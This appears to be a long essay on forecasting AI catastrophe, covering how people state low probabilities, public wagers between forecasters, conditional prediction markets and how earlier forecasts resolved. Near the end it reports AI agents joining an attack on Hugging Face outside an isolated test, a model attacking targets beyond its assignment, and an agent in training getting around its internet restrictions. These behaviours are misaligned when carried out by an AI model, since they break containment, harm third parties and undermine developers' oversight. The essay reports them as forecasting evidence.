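Even skeptics who give a number may struggle to give a meaningful one. At the start of FRI's 2023 study, their answers for U ranged from one in a billion (0.0000001%) to 3%. The highest was 30 million times the lowest, a difference of about 25 bits. The concerned group's answers ranged from 4% to 65%, a difference of about 5.5 bits. The two camps' medians were 8.4 bits apart, so the most and least worried skeptics disagreed with each other far more than the typical skeptic disagreed with the typical concerned participant.

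Most of this disagreement disappears when measured in percentage points. The skeptic who answered 3% accounted for half of the group's initial average of 0.54%. The lowest answer rose a thousandfold during the study, from one in a billion to one in a million (0.0001%), with almost no effect on the average. Whether that difference matters depends on the decision being made, but it is hard to see what evidence about AI the participants could have used to tell which answer was right.

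Errors near zero are also lopsided. If a person's best-informed answer is 0.01%, they can easily guess one percentage point too high, but they can't guess more than 0.01 points too low. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an end-of-scale effect, which leads people to overestimate low probabilities. This effect supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that the published averages are too high.

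But there is also a reason to distrust the lowest answers. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is correct:

P(U) = P(argument sound) × P(U if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(U if flawed)

Suppose a skeptic's argument implies that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in 100,000 to the risk, which is ten thousand times the original estimate. To defend one in a billion, the skeptic would have to be almost certain that the argument is sound, or think the risk is tiny even if the argument fails.

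The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. The new AI median is 600,000 times lower than the original 2%, a change of about 19 bits, more than twice the gap between the medians of FRI's two camps.

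The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. A survey that gave the lightning example as a percentage could help separate their effects. Earlier research suggests that the format has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", so someone who wants to express a faint worry might choose a smaller probability in the second format. FRI found a difference in that direction, but this effect alone could hardly account for a factor of 600,000.

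Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be less affected by wording, but it still affects experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI experts either for the year by which an event would have a given probability, or for its probability by a given year. The two versions should lead to the same forecasts, yet the answers differed on every prediction question, and the researchers averaged them. The survey was about when AI would reach certain abilities, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for very small probabilities of catastrophe.

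In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI has since named better methods for eliciting low probabilities as a research topic. In the meantime, a questioner can ask for the same probability both as a percentage and as a "1 in X" chance. If someone answers 0.1% and then 1 in 10 million, the questioner learns that they think catastrophe very unlikely, and that calculations based on either number deserve little trust.

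### Agreeing on observations instead

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, wrote down what members of both camps expect without asking anyone for a probability of catastrophe. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft of the essay, which appeared that November. They list eleven points of agreement, five of them about the future:

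- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually, and people whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to switch to others.
- If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal.
- AI systems will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks.
- AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
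- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The other six are mostly about what to do. Both sides think alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They don't want current systems to control nuclear weapons or other critical systems. They favor transparency and independent audits, more technical expertise in government, and wider use of AI in the economy. They also want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

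The agreement on forecasts is looser than it looks, because vague wording can hide the differences in probability that a test needs. The group thinks it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems will have mastered every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. Someone who gives the flight-booking failure a 20% chance and someone who gives it 60% could both say this, yet a failure would favor the second person's forecast by 3 to 1.

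The essay does contain some observations that would count against one side:

| Observation | Whose view it would count against | Date given | Probability given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong AGI is developed and deployed | Narayanan and Kapoor's, as they say themselves | Within a decade | None from them |
| AI improves itself recursively | Narayanan and Kapoor's, as they say themselves | None | None |
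| AI outperforms people in nearly every job | Narayanan and Kapoor's, by implication | Within 50 years | None |
| Strong AGI fails to arrive | The *AI 2027* authors', by implication | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | 50% by each date |
| AI still can't handle simple online tasks reliably | The *AI 2027* authors', by implication | After about 2035 | "Probably" fixed by then |

Narayanan and Kapoor are more explicit about what would prove them wrong, while *AI 2027* comes closer to giving probabilities. But median arrival dates for strong AGI provide only a weak test. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, so he gives about a 50% chance that strong AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year. If it hasn't, someone who was certain of that outcome would beat him by only one bit on a logarithmic score. The medians also moved. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, they were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031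 for both Eli Lifland and his coauthor Thomas Larsen. By November, Kokotajlo's was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033, so anyone scoring them has to say which version they are using.

The two sides also agree on some observations but not on what they would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think many benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the real-world ability people take them to measure. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap but considers it smaller. It treats a few tests, including RE-Bench, which covers AI research tasks, as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. A record score on RE-Bench could therefore shorten *AI 2027*'s timelines while barely changing Narayanan and Kapoor's views.

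The group said it was still working on metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance. A separate group at the research organization RAND also looked for common ground. Its paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), argues that humanity needs an environment in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and a global security system that keeps rival powers stable. People from both camps could accept these goals without committing to a forecast.

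A reader of the Asterisk essay asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The reader suggested that an AI system able to handle complicated travel bookings after seeing 10 examples instead of 10,000 would challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI needs long experience in the real world. For the *AI 2027* side, the reader imagined AI doing 60 to 70% of AI research tasks by 2027 while people still supplied the important ideas, and asked whether progress would then stay gradual. If the travel question had a date and a judge, Narayanan and Kapoor could answer it without giving up their objection to P(U), because they would be giving only the probability of a milestone.

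## Wagers and conditional markets

A skeptic who won't state a probability may still accept a bet, and the odds they accept limit what their probability can be. The economist Bryan Caplan expects AI to take decades to change the world, as electricity did. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays FRI's skeptics had to read, suspects the change will be much more dramatic. Under the bet described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in some year by the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

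If Karnofsky gives this event a probability p, he expects to win $5,000 × p and lose $1,000 × (1 − p). The bet is therefore worth taking for him if p is above one in six, or about 17%, and for Caplan if his own probability is below that. Assuming both want the money, Karnofsky's probability is at least 17% and Caplan's is at most 17%. The bet doesn't show how far apart they are, since Caplan's probability could be 16% or 0.01%.

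The bet also gives little information about risk, because Karnofsky wins if AI makes the world rich (growth of about 7% a year would quadruple output in 20 years) or if a disaster halves the economy. Caplan says Karnofsky hasn't decided which outcome is more likely.

### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on human extinction can't work because the pessimist could never collect, so the optimist can safely promise any sum. Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan (2017) announced that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before January 1, 2030.

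*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists the full terms, which make it easy to tell who has won. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking around on Earth. The bet covers less than FRI's ultimate question, because a permanent collapse that left half a million survivors would be an existential catastrophe by FRI's definition but a win for Caplan.

It is tempting to conclude that Yudkowsky must have thought doom by 2030 at least 50% likely, because he has to repay double. But he also has the use of the money for 13 years. Suppose a pessimist can earn a real interest rate r on savings, meaning the rate after inflation. To be sure of having $200 in 13 years, they would have to set aside $200 / (1 + r)^13 today. They will owe the money only if the world survives, so the expected cost today is (1 − p) times that amount. The bet is worth taking if this cost is less than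 the $100 they receive, which means:

p > 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

| Real interest rate | Savings needed today to repay $200 | Break-even probability of doom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 2% | $155 | 35% |
| 5% | $106 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $100 | about 0% |

At 5%, the $100 very nearly covers the repayment, so even a small chance of never having to repay makes the bet worthwhile.

Caplan's side of the bet is even weaker evidence of his beliefs. Savings would be useless to him if the world ended, so he only has to compare what he would have in 2030, with and without the bet, if it survives. He describes the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, and says he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause. Someone who thought doom fairly likely could profit from taking Caplan's side as long as they would otherwise have saved the money.

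A similar argument applies to the pessimist. A bank can't collect after extinction either, and at a 2% real rate, repaying a $100 loan after 13 years costs only $129. A pessimist who can borrow at that rate should take the loan instead of the bet, however likely they think extinction is. The break-even probabilities in the table are therefore informative only about people who can't borrow cheaply and who are betting for the money.

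Later versions of the bet run for less time, which makes them a stricter test. In 2024, Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI on behalf of Greg Colbourn, one of its supporters. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, explains that Colbourn must pay back twice as much, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are still alive. Over three years and eight months, even at a 5% real interest rate, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of never having to repay is about 40%. He wrote in the comments that he put that chance at about 50%.

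Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million, so he worried more about Colbourn not paying than about extinction. He calculated that the bet would beat investing in shares if he received at least 60% of the money, and he expected to get about 90%. He could have asked for collateral, but a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 would have less to spend before the extinction they expect than if they hadn't bet. One commenter had heard, from someone who asked a lawyer, that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

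Colbourn said he bet mainly to show that he took his beliefs seriously. Another commenter objected that he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI himself and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan without a stable income, and that the cryptocurrency-backed loans he could get charged about 10% interest. A third commenter thought that people who make losing bets for publicity make all such bets less informative. This worry is reasonable, because someone who values the publicity enough might accept Colbourn's terms while giving doom a probability well below 40%.

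In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he repeated his 2017 wager with Yudkowsky, this time with Colbourn (whose name he spells "Colburn"). Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030. With less than four years to run, the break-even probability of the world ending, at 5% annual interest, is again about 40%, compared with 6% for the original bet.

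Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But someone who gives doom a 50% chance still has a 50% chance of having to repay those debts, and may care more about preventing the catastrophe than about spending money before it.

### Bets on what AI will be able to do

Both sides can collect on a bet about a nearer milestone. In the terms used earlier, they are betting on P(C).

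In 2022, a forum post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* with seven milestones. Three were high scores on the benchmarks MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), MATH (competition problems) and APPS (programming). The others were a training run on $1 billion of hardware, a gold medal at the Olympiad, a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and Tesla cars that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. They would win the bet if no more than one milestone had been reached by the deadline.

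Two people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the deadline of January 1, 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 deadline and staked $1,500 against their $500, so he needed at least a 75% chance that two or more milestones would be reached to break even on average. Barnett said he expected to lose that version, but he and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

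Commenters pointed out that someone could agree with the original post and still refuse both bets, since a person who gives an event a 30% chance has no reason to bet on it at even odds. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier to reach than AGI, and that anyone who thought AGI might be imminent should give them a much higher chance than 30%.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, years before either deadline. Barnett had relied on descriptions of MATH as a very difficult test. After an AI system far exceeded the previous record on it, he looked at the problems himself and estimated that about 80% were routine. That record, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. In a retrospective, he found weaknesses in almost all the milestones and said he was surprised that more people hadn't bet against him. More than three years after the offer,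 AI systems had reached the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the ones for dishes and driving.

*AI Bet!* describes a wager between Caplan and Barnett, in which Barnett expects AI to do well on Caplan's economics exams by January 2029 and Caplan doubts it. The bet concerns the speed of AI progress and doesn't cover whether AI would be dangerous. Even as a test of speed it is narrow, because Barnett saw a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) said his views had shifted substantially toward shorter timelines. He explained in later comments that his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047.

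In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Kelvin announced a wager with Michael Vassar on the Olympiad, the same contest as in the Christiano–Yudkowsky prediction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was named to judge any dispute over the result. The announcement gives no odds, so we can't infer a bound on either bettor's probability. The gold-medal scores of July 2025 seem to meet the bet's terms, which did not require the developers to publish the system.

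Vassar also asked Kelvin in advance what he would conclude if AI didn't even come close. Kelvin answered that superintelligence would be further away than he thought, and that the obstacle was probably a lack of good search algorithms, more than computing power or model size. Few wagers include a statement like this. But Kelvin's answer was about when superintelligence would arrive and what was delaying it, so we still don't know how the result would change either man's estimate of catastrophe. One commenter expected AI to master mathematics while remaining incompetent at most real tasks, so a gold medal would not have alarmed them. They said they weren't very pessimistic partly because ability in one such area tends to come without ability in the others.

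The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a broader bet in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert customer. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, so Brundage can't win unless AI can do at least one of them.

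Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus's acceptance implies only that he puts Brundage's chance below 91%, and the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They have also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity is nearly as good as his own, he has little to lose and might accept the bet even if he thinks his chance of winning is well below 91%.

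In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The bet is still open, and a panel of judges both men approved may take months after the deadline to decide it. Here too the disagreement is about speed. Brundage wants society to be able to slow AI down, and Marcus worries that rapid progress will outpace work on alignment.

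### How a conditional market works

A bet on a milestone gives information about P(C). A conditional market is meant to estimate P(U given C) as well. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* explains the mechanism with a climate treaty, and it works the same way for AI. Suppose traders want to know how likely an AI disaster is if a strict international AI law passes. The disaster has to be one that most people would survive, because otherwise the winners couldn't collect their money.

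1. Traders buy and sell a contract on the disaster happening by 2050, on the condition that the law passes by 2030. Say the price is 12 cents.
2. If the law hasn't passed by the end of 2030, the market cancels all trades and everyone gets their money back.
3. If the law has passed, the contract stays in force. It pays $1 if the disaster happens by 2050 and nothing if it doesn't.

Someone who pays 12 cents gains 88 cents if the law passes and the disaster follows, and loses 12 cents if the law passes and the disaster doesn't follow. They expect to break even if they think the disaster has a 12% chance given that the law passes. The law's chance of passing doesn't matter, because they get their 12 cents back if it fails. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains the same rule with another 12-cent contract. If the market works well, the price should settle near the traders' P(U given C).

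A second market can estimate the probability if the law doesn't pass, or someone can calculate it from other prices, as FRI did with its participants' answers. Dynomight gives a real example from a 2022 market that used internet points. Traders gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the implied chance if it didn't was 5.4%.

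In a conditional question pair on Metaculus, forecasters directly estimate the probability of an outcome both if a condition is met and if it isn't. Once the condition is settled, the site annuls the half that no longer applies and scores the other half when its outcome is known. Forecasters stake no money, so none is tied up while they wait for their scores.

A market price combines traders' views into one number. A price of 10 cents could mean that every trader is near 10%, or that pessimists at 30% are trading with optimists near zero. A question pair can show which is true if the site keeps the individual forecasts.

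*If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, is about whether Yudkowsky would then admit that he was wrong. The condition is that AI systems earn a larger share of world output than human workers and that some people are still alive within the following two years. In December 2025, traders gave a 46% chance that he would admit it. Traders who survived could collect their winnings, but the outcome depends on a public admission, which may not match what Yudkowsky believes.

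### Why the price doesn't measure the effect

Suppose a law halves the risk of disaster wherever it passes, but countries mostly pass it when AI already looks alarming. In this invented example, there are 1,000 equally likely futures:

| How AI looks | Does the law pass? | Futures | Disasters | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming | Yes | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Alarming | No | 50 | 20 | 40% |
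| Calm | Yes | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Calm | No | 750 | 30 | 4% |

The law passes in 200 futures, 31 of which contain a disaster, so a perfect conditional market would price the contract conditional on passage at 15.5 cents. The law fails in 800 futures, 50 of which contain a disaster, so the contract conditional on failure would cost about 6 cents. A legislator who compared the two prices might conclude that the law more than doubles the risk, when the law halves it.

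Both prices are still correct as conditional probabilities. The overall risk is 8.1%, and someone who hears that the law has passed should raise their estimate to 15.5%, because the law's passage is evidence that AI looks alarming. Most of FRI's participants seem to have used this all-things-considered reading. To find the effect of the law itself, we would compare the risk if it passed in all 1,000 futures (5.6%) with the risk if it never passed (11.2%).

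Prices can also differ when a choice has no effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical presidential election in which the chance of a nuclear attack is one in three if one candidate wins and one in four if the other does, even though the election result has no effect on whether an attack happens. The outcome can also cause the choice. If a small AI disaster frightens legislators into passing a law, the law will be associated with disasters it did not cause.

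Dynomight considers several remedies. Traders could bet separately on alarming and calm futures, which would recover the correct comparisons in the table (20% against 40%, and 2% against 4%). But somebody would have to define "alarming" beforehand, and other hidden causes might remain. Requiring the law to pass well before the disaster would rule out backward causation but wouldn't remove the effect of how AI looked at the time.

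The most reliable remedy is to decide at random. A government could announce that it will roll a 20-sided die before deciding on a proposed law. If the die lands on 1 to 19, all trades are canceled and the government decides however it likes. If it lands on 20, a coin flip decides and the trades stand. Traders would then have a reason to estimate the law's effects, because whenever their trades count, the law's passage doesn't depend on how dangerous AI looks. It's hard to imagine governments settling an AI treaty this way, but a safety team could more easily use this method to choose between two training methods.

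### Long waits, thin markets and disputed results

Few people want to leave money in a bet for years. One critic of the 2022 offer calculated that a winner of the 2030 version would earn 33% over eight years, less than they could expect from an index fund. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to replace the bet with a series of two-year contracts. For conditional markets, a commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggested running 1,000 markets at once and announcing that all but one, chosen at random, would be canceled. Traders could then use the same money in every market, since they could lose it in only one.

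Traders can also make money faster elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* complains that important questions are often long-term, conditional or hard to resolve. It says there are possible solutions, but little reason to pursue them while sports betting is so profitable.

In a thin market, a single trader can move the price a lot. Traders had staked only a few hundred units of play money on the Yudkowsky question, and not many more on another Manifold market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. In February 2025, more than a year after Barnett and Besiroglu had both conceded the 2026 bet, its price still implied an 8% chance that they would win. They could still have won on the literal terms, but so little was staked that the 8% is weak evidence of how likely this was. A sponsor could attract more traders by putting money into the market.

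Precise terms can also cause disputes. One of the 2022 milestones required a score above 80% on every MMLU task, so a system that averaged 86% could still fail. Barnett conceded early, partly because he thought any win would probably be on a technicality. Marcus and Brundage gave their judges broad discretion, and Karnofsky is letting Caplan himself judge their bet. This avoids some arguments about wording but requires both sides to trust the judge.

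Many people won't bet. Caplan says that for nine years after 2017, nobody except Yudkowsky tried to make the end-of-the-world bet with him. But after Grilo announced his wager, several commenters wanted to bet against Colbourn on similar terms. The optimists' side was attractive because, if Colbourn pays, it doubles their money in under four years, a real return of about 21% a year. With several people willing to lend, a pessimist could probably ask for better terms. If Colbourn had to repay only 1.5 times the money, the break-even probability at a 5% annual discount rate would fall from about 40% to 20%, and people with more moderate fears could take the bet.

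## What happened when predictions came due

Most of the bets and forecasts described so far are still open, but enough have come due that we can check who was more accurate and whether people changed their minds as they said they would. The largest set of results comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

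### The tournament's first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they had given to four AI results that occurred. The last two columns compare the groups:

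| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio | Bits for the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gold medal at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 1.9 |

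The median superforecaster had expected an AI system to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median domain expert in 2030. It happened in 2025, just within the deadline for Yudkowsky's one-bit win over Christiano.

If the four results were unrelated, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, or six bits. But language models produced all four, so anyone who misjudged language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four. Counting only the largest ratio gives 3.7 to 1, and a fair figure is somewhere between the two. The experts' forecasts were still poor, giving these results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

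The experts' lead disappears when all 38 questions are counted. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

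Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly, so a forecaster could do well by expecting little to change. The same expectation leads people to give catastrophe a low probability. It worked least well on the AI questions, which matter most here.

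The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. An onlooker therefore can't settle the argument about extinction by siding with whoever forecast best. But the accuracy score covers every subject, so it can't show whether the people who forecast AI best were more worried about AI.

Forecasts made only a year ahead have missed by less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with AI systems' actual scores. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Different people were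 answering different questions, so the smaller errors don't show that anyone learned from the tournament. They do suggest that camps trying to prove each other wrong with one-year benchmark forecasts will often find that both were about right.

### A condition met five years early

The tournament questions tested P(C), the forecast probability that the condition would occur. A conditional prediction in a later study of biological risk could be examined unusually early because its condition came true within months.

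Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked for the same probability if AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median expert's answer rose to 1.5% if AI had by then matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

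Under the coherence rule, a person with those two estimates could give the condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. Participants did think the condition was unlikely, and the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030.

A model had probably met this condition before the study was published. The researchers had the test run on existing systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists as of April 2025. A second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably been met too.

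If the participants meant what they said, their estimates should then have moved to about 1.5%. Williams and colleagues report no second round of forecasts, so it isn't known whether anyone revised their estimate this way.

A later survey offers an indirect clue. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for almost the same probability. Their definition of an outbreak for 2028 was slightly broader, because $1 trillion of damage would also count. The median answer was again 0.3%, although the condition that was supposed to raise it to 1.5% had been true for months.

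This doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. The two surveys had different samples, and some people in the second survey may not have heard about o3. Others may have thought that safeguards had improved. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented misuse of their models and firms that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

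The first group may also have read more into the condition than it contained. People asked in advance to imagine AI matching top virologists may picture AI that helps amateurs make viruses. The actual event was a high test score, and a randomized trial soon showed how different that could be from helping amateurs make viruses.

The trial was the reason for the second survey. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials for laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The table shows the percentage who completed all three core tasks, along with the median forecasts:

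| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages represent about nine successful people in all, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. The result still surprised most forecasters, who had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

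Active Site had wanted forecasters to say beforehand how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk. After the trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, as expected, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But Parry and colleagues compare each new estimate only with the old one, and not with the estimate that person had given in advance for this result, so their analysis doesn't show whether people follow their own conditional predictions.

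Their estimates also moved noticeably closer together. The forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, and either could have caused this. They still converged more than the two camps in the 2023 study did in two months of argument.

Researchers could repeat the trial with newer models, and the forecasters have already said how the result would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the others succeeded, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters expect a smaller effect. Their median forecast is that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

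### The questions for 2030, as of October 2026

The 2023 study's questions have more than three years left to run, but events already bear on some of them. The table compares four of them with the public record up to early October 2026. The last column gives an informal reading of that record. The Forecasting Research Institute has not resolved these questions, and a panel would make the final decision on several of them.

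| Question for 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | What a yes would be worth | Reading so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 4.6 bits for the concerned | Not met |
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 1 bit for the skeptics | Open, awaiting checks |
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 0.1 bits for the skeptics | Open, because of the wording |
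| A developer tries to disable its own AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 2.6 bits for the concerned | Looks met on a broad reading |

The full rules for autonomous replication in Rosenberg and colleagues require plans to be "detailed and executable" and AI models to obtain resources without help. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides by majority vote.

Two findings from 2026 come close to this standard. METR reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the software company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release OpenAI model, with its cyber safeguards switched off, had sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulation. Both findings concern AI systems exceeding their instructions, but neither amounts to a conclusion that models can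 copy themselves, support themselves and resist being turned off.

The lack of a yes so far is weak evidence about which camp is right. If the concerned group had spread their 25% evenly over the period, they would have put the chance of a yes by now at about 11%, and its absence would favor the skeptics by less than 0.2 bits. Anyone who expected the danger to grow as AI improved would have put most of the 25% later, which makes the absence even weaker evidence.

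**Mathematics.** The question is whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. AI counts as responsible if researchers at Open Philanthropy judge that people used prompts to an AI system to identify "the key pieces of a solution". This is one of the few questions about what AI can do on which the skeptics gave the higher probability.

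A few months ago the answer would have been no. By August 2026, according to a forecaster in Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen obscure open questions. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. In October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, warning that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. The question would resolve to yes if the Navier–Stokes claim turns out to be a complete and correct solution, but a partial result wouldn't count.

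A yes would favor the skeptics' forecasts by 2 to 1, though many people would take it as a sign that the concerned camp was right about the pace of AI. It would hardly change either group's estimate of catastrophe (U). The concerned group's median would be 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no, and the skeptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%.

The coding question is whether, by 2030, AI will "reliably" write "bug-free" programs longer than 10,000 lines. AI now writes a lot of software. For example, Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But that figure measures how much code AI writes, while the question is about how often a long program has no bugs, a standard that professional programmers seldom meet either. A judge could answer yes or no today, depending on how strictly they read "reliably" and "bug-free".

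The outcome makes little difference, because the camps' forecasts of the event were almost the same. The event happening would matter somewhat to the concerned group, whose median for U is 25% if it happens and 16% if it doesn't. The skeptics' median for U is 0.12% either way.

**Shutdown after power-seeking.** The question is whether developers will try to "disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power even once. Many behaviors count as seeking power, including hacking on the system's own initiative, taking a large amount of computing power, and getting around its developers' attempts to restrain it.

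The attack on Hugging Face seems to qualify as hacking, though a strict judge might object that the agents were taking a hacking test at the time. OpenAI moved to contain the agents. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the company stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models.

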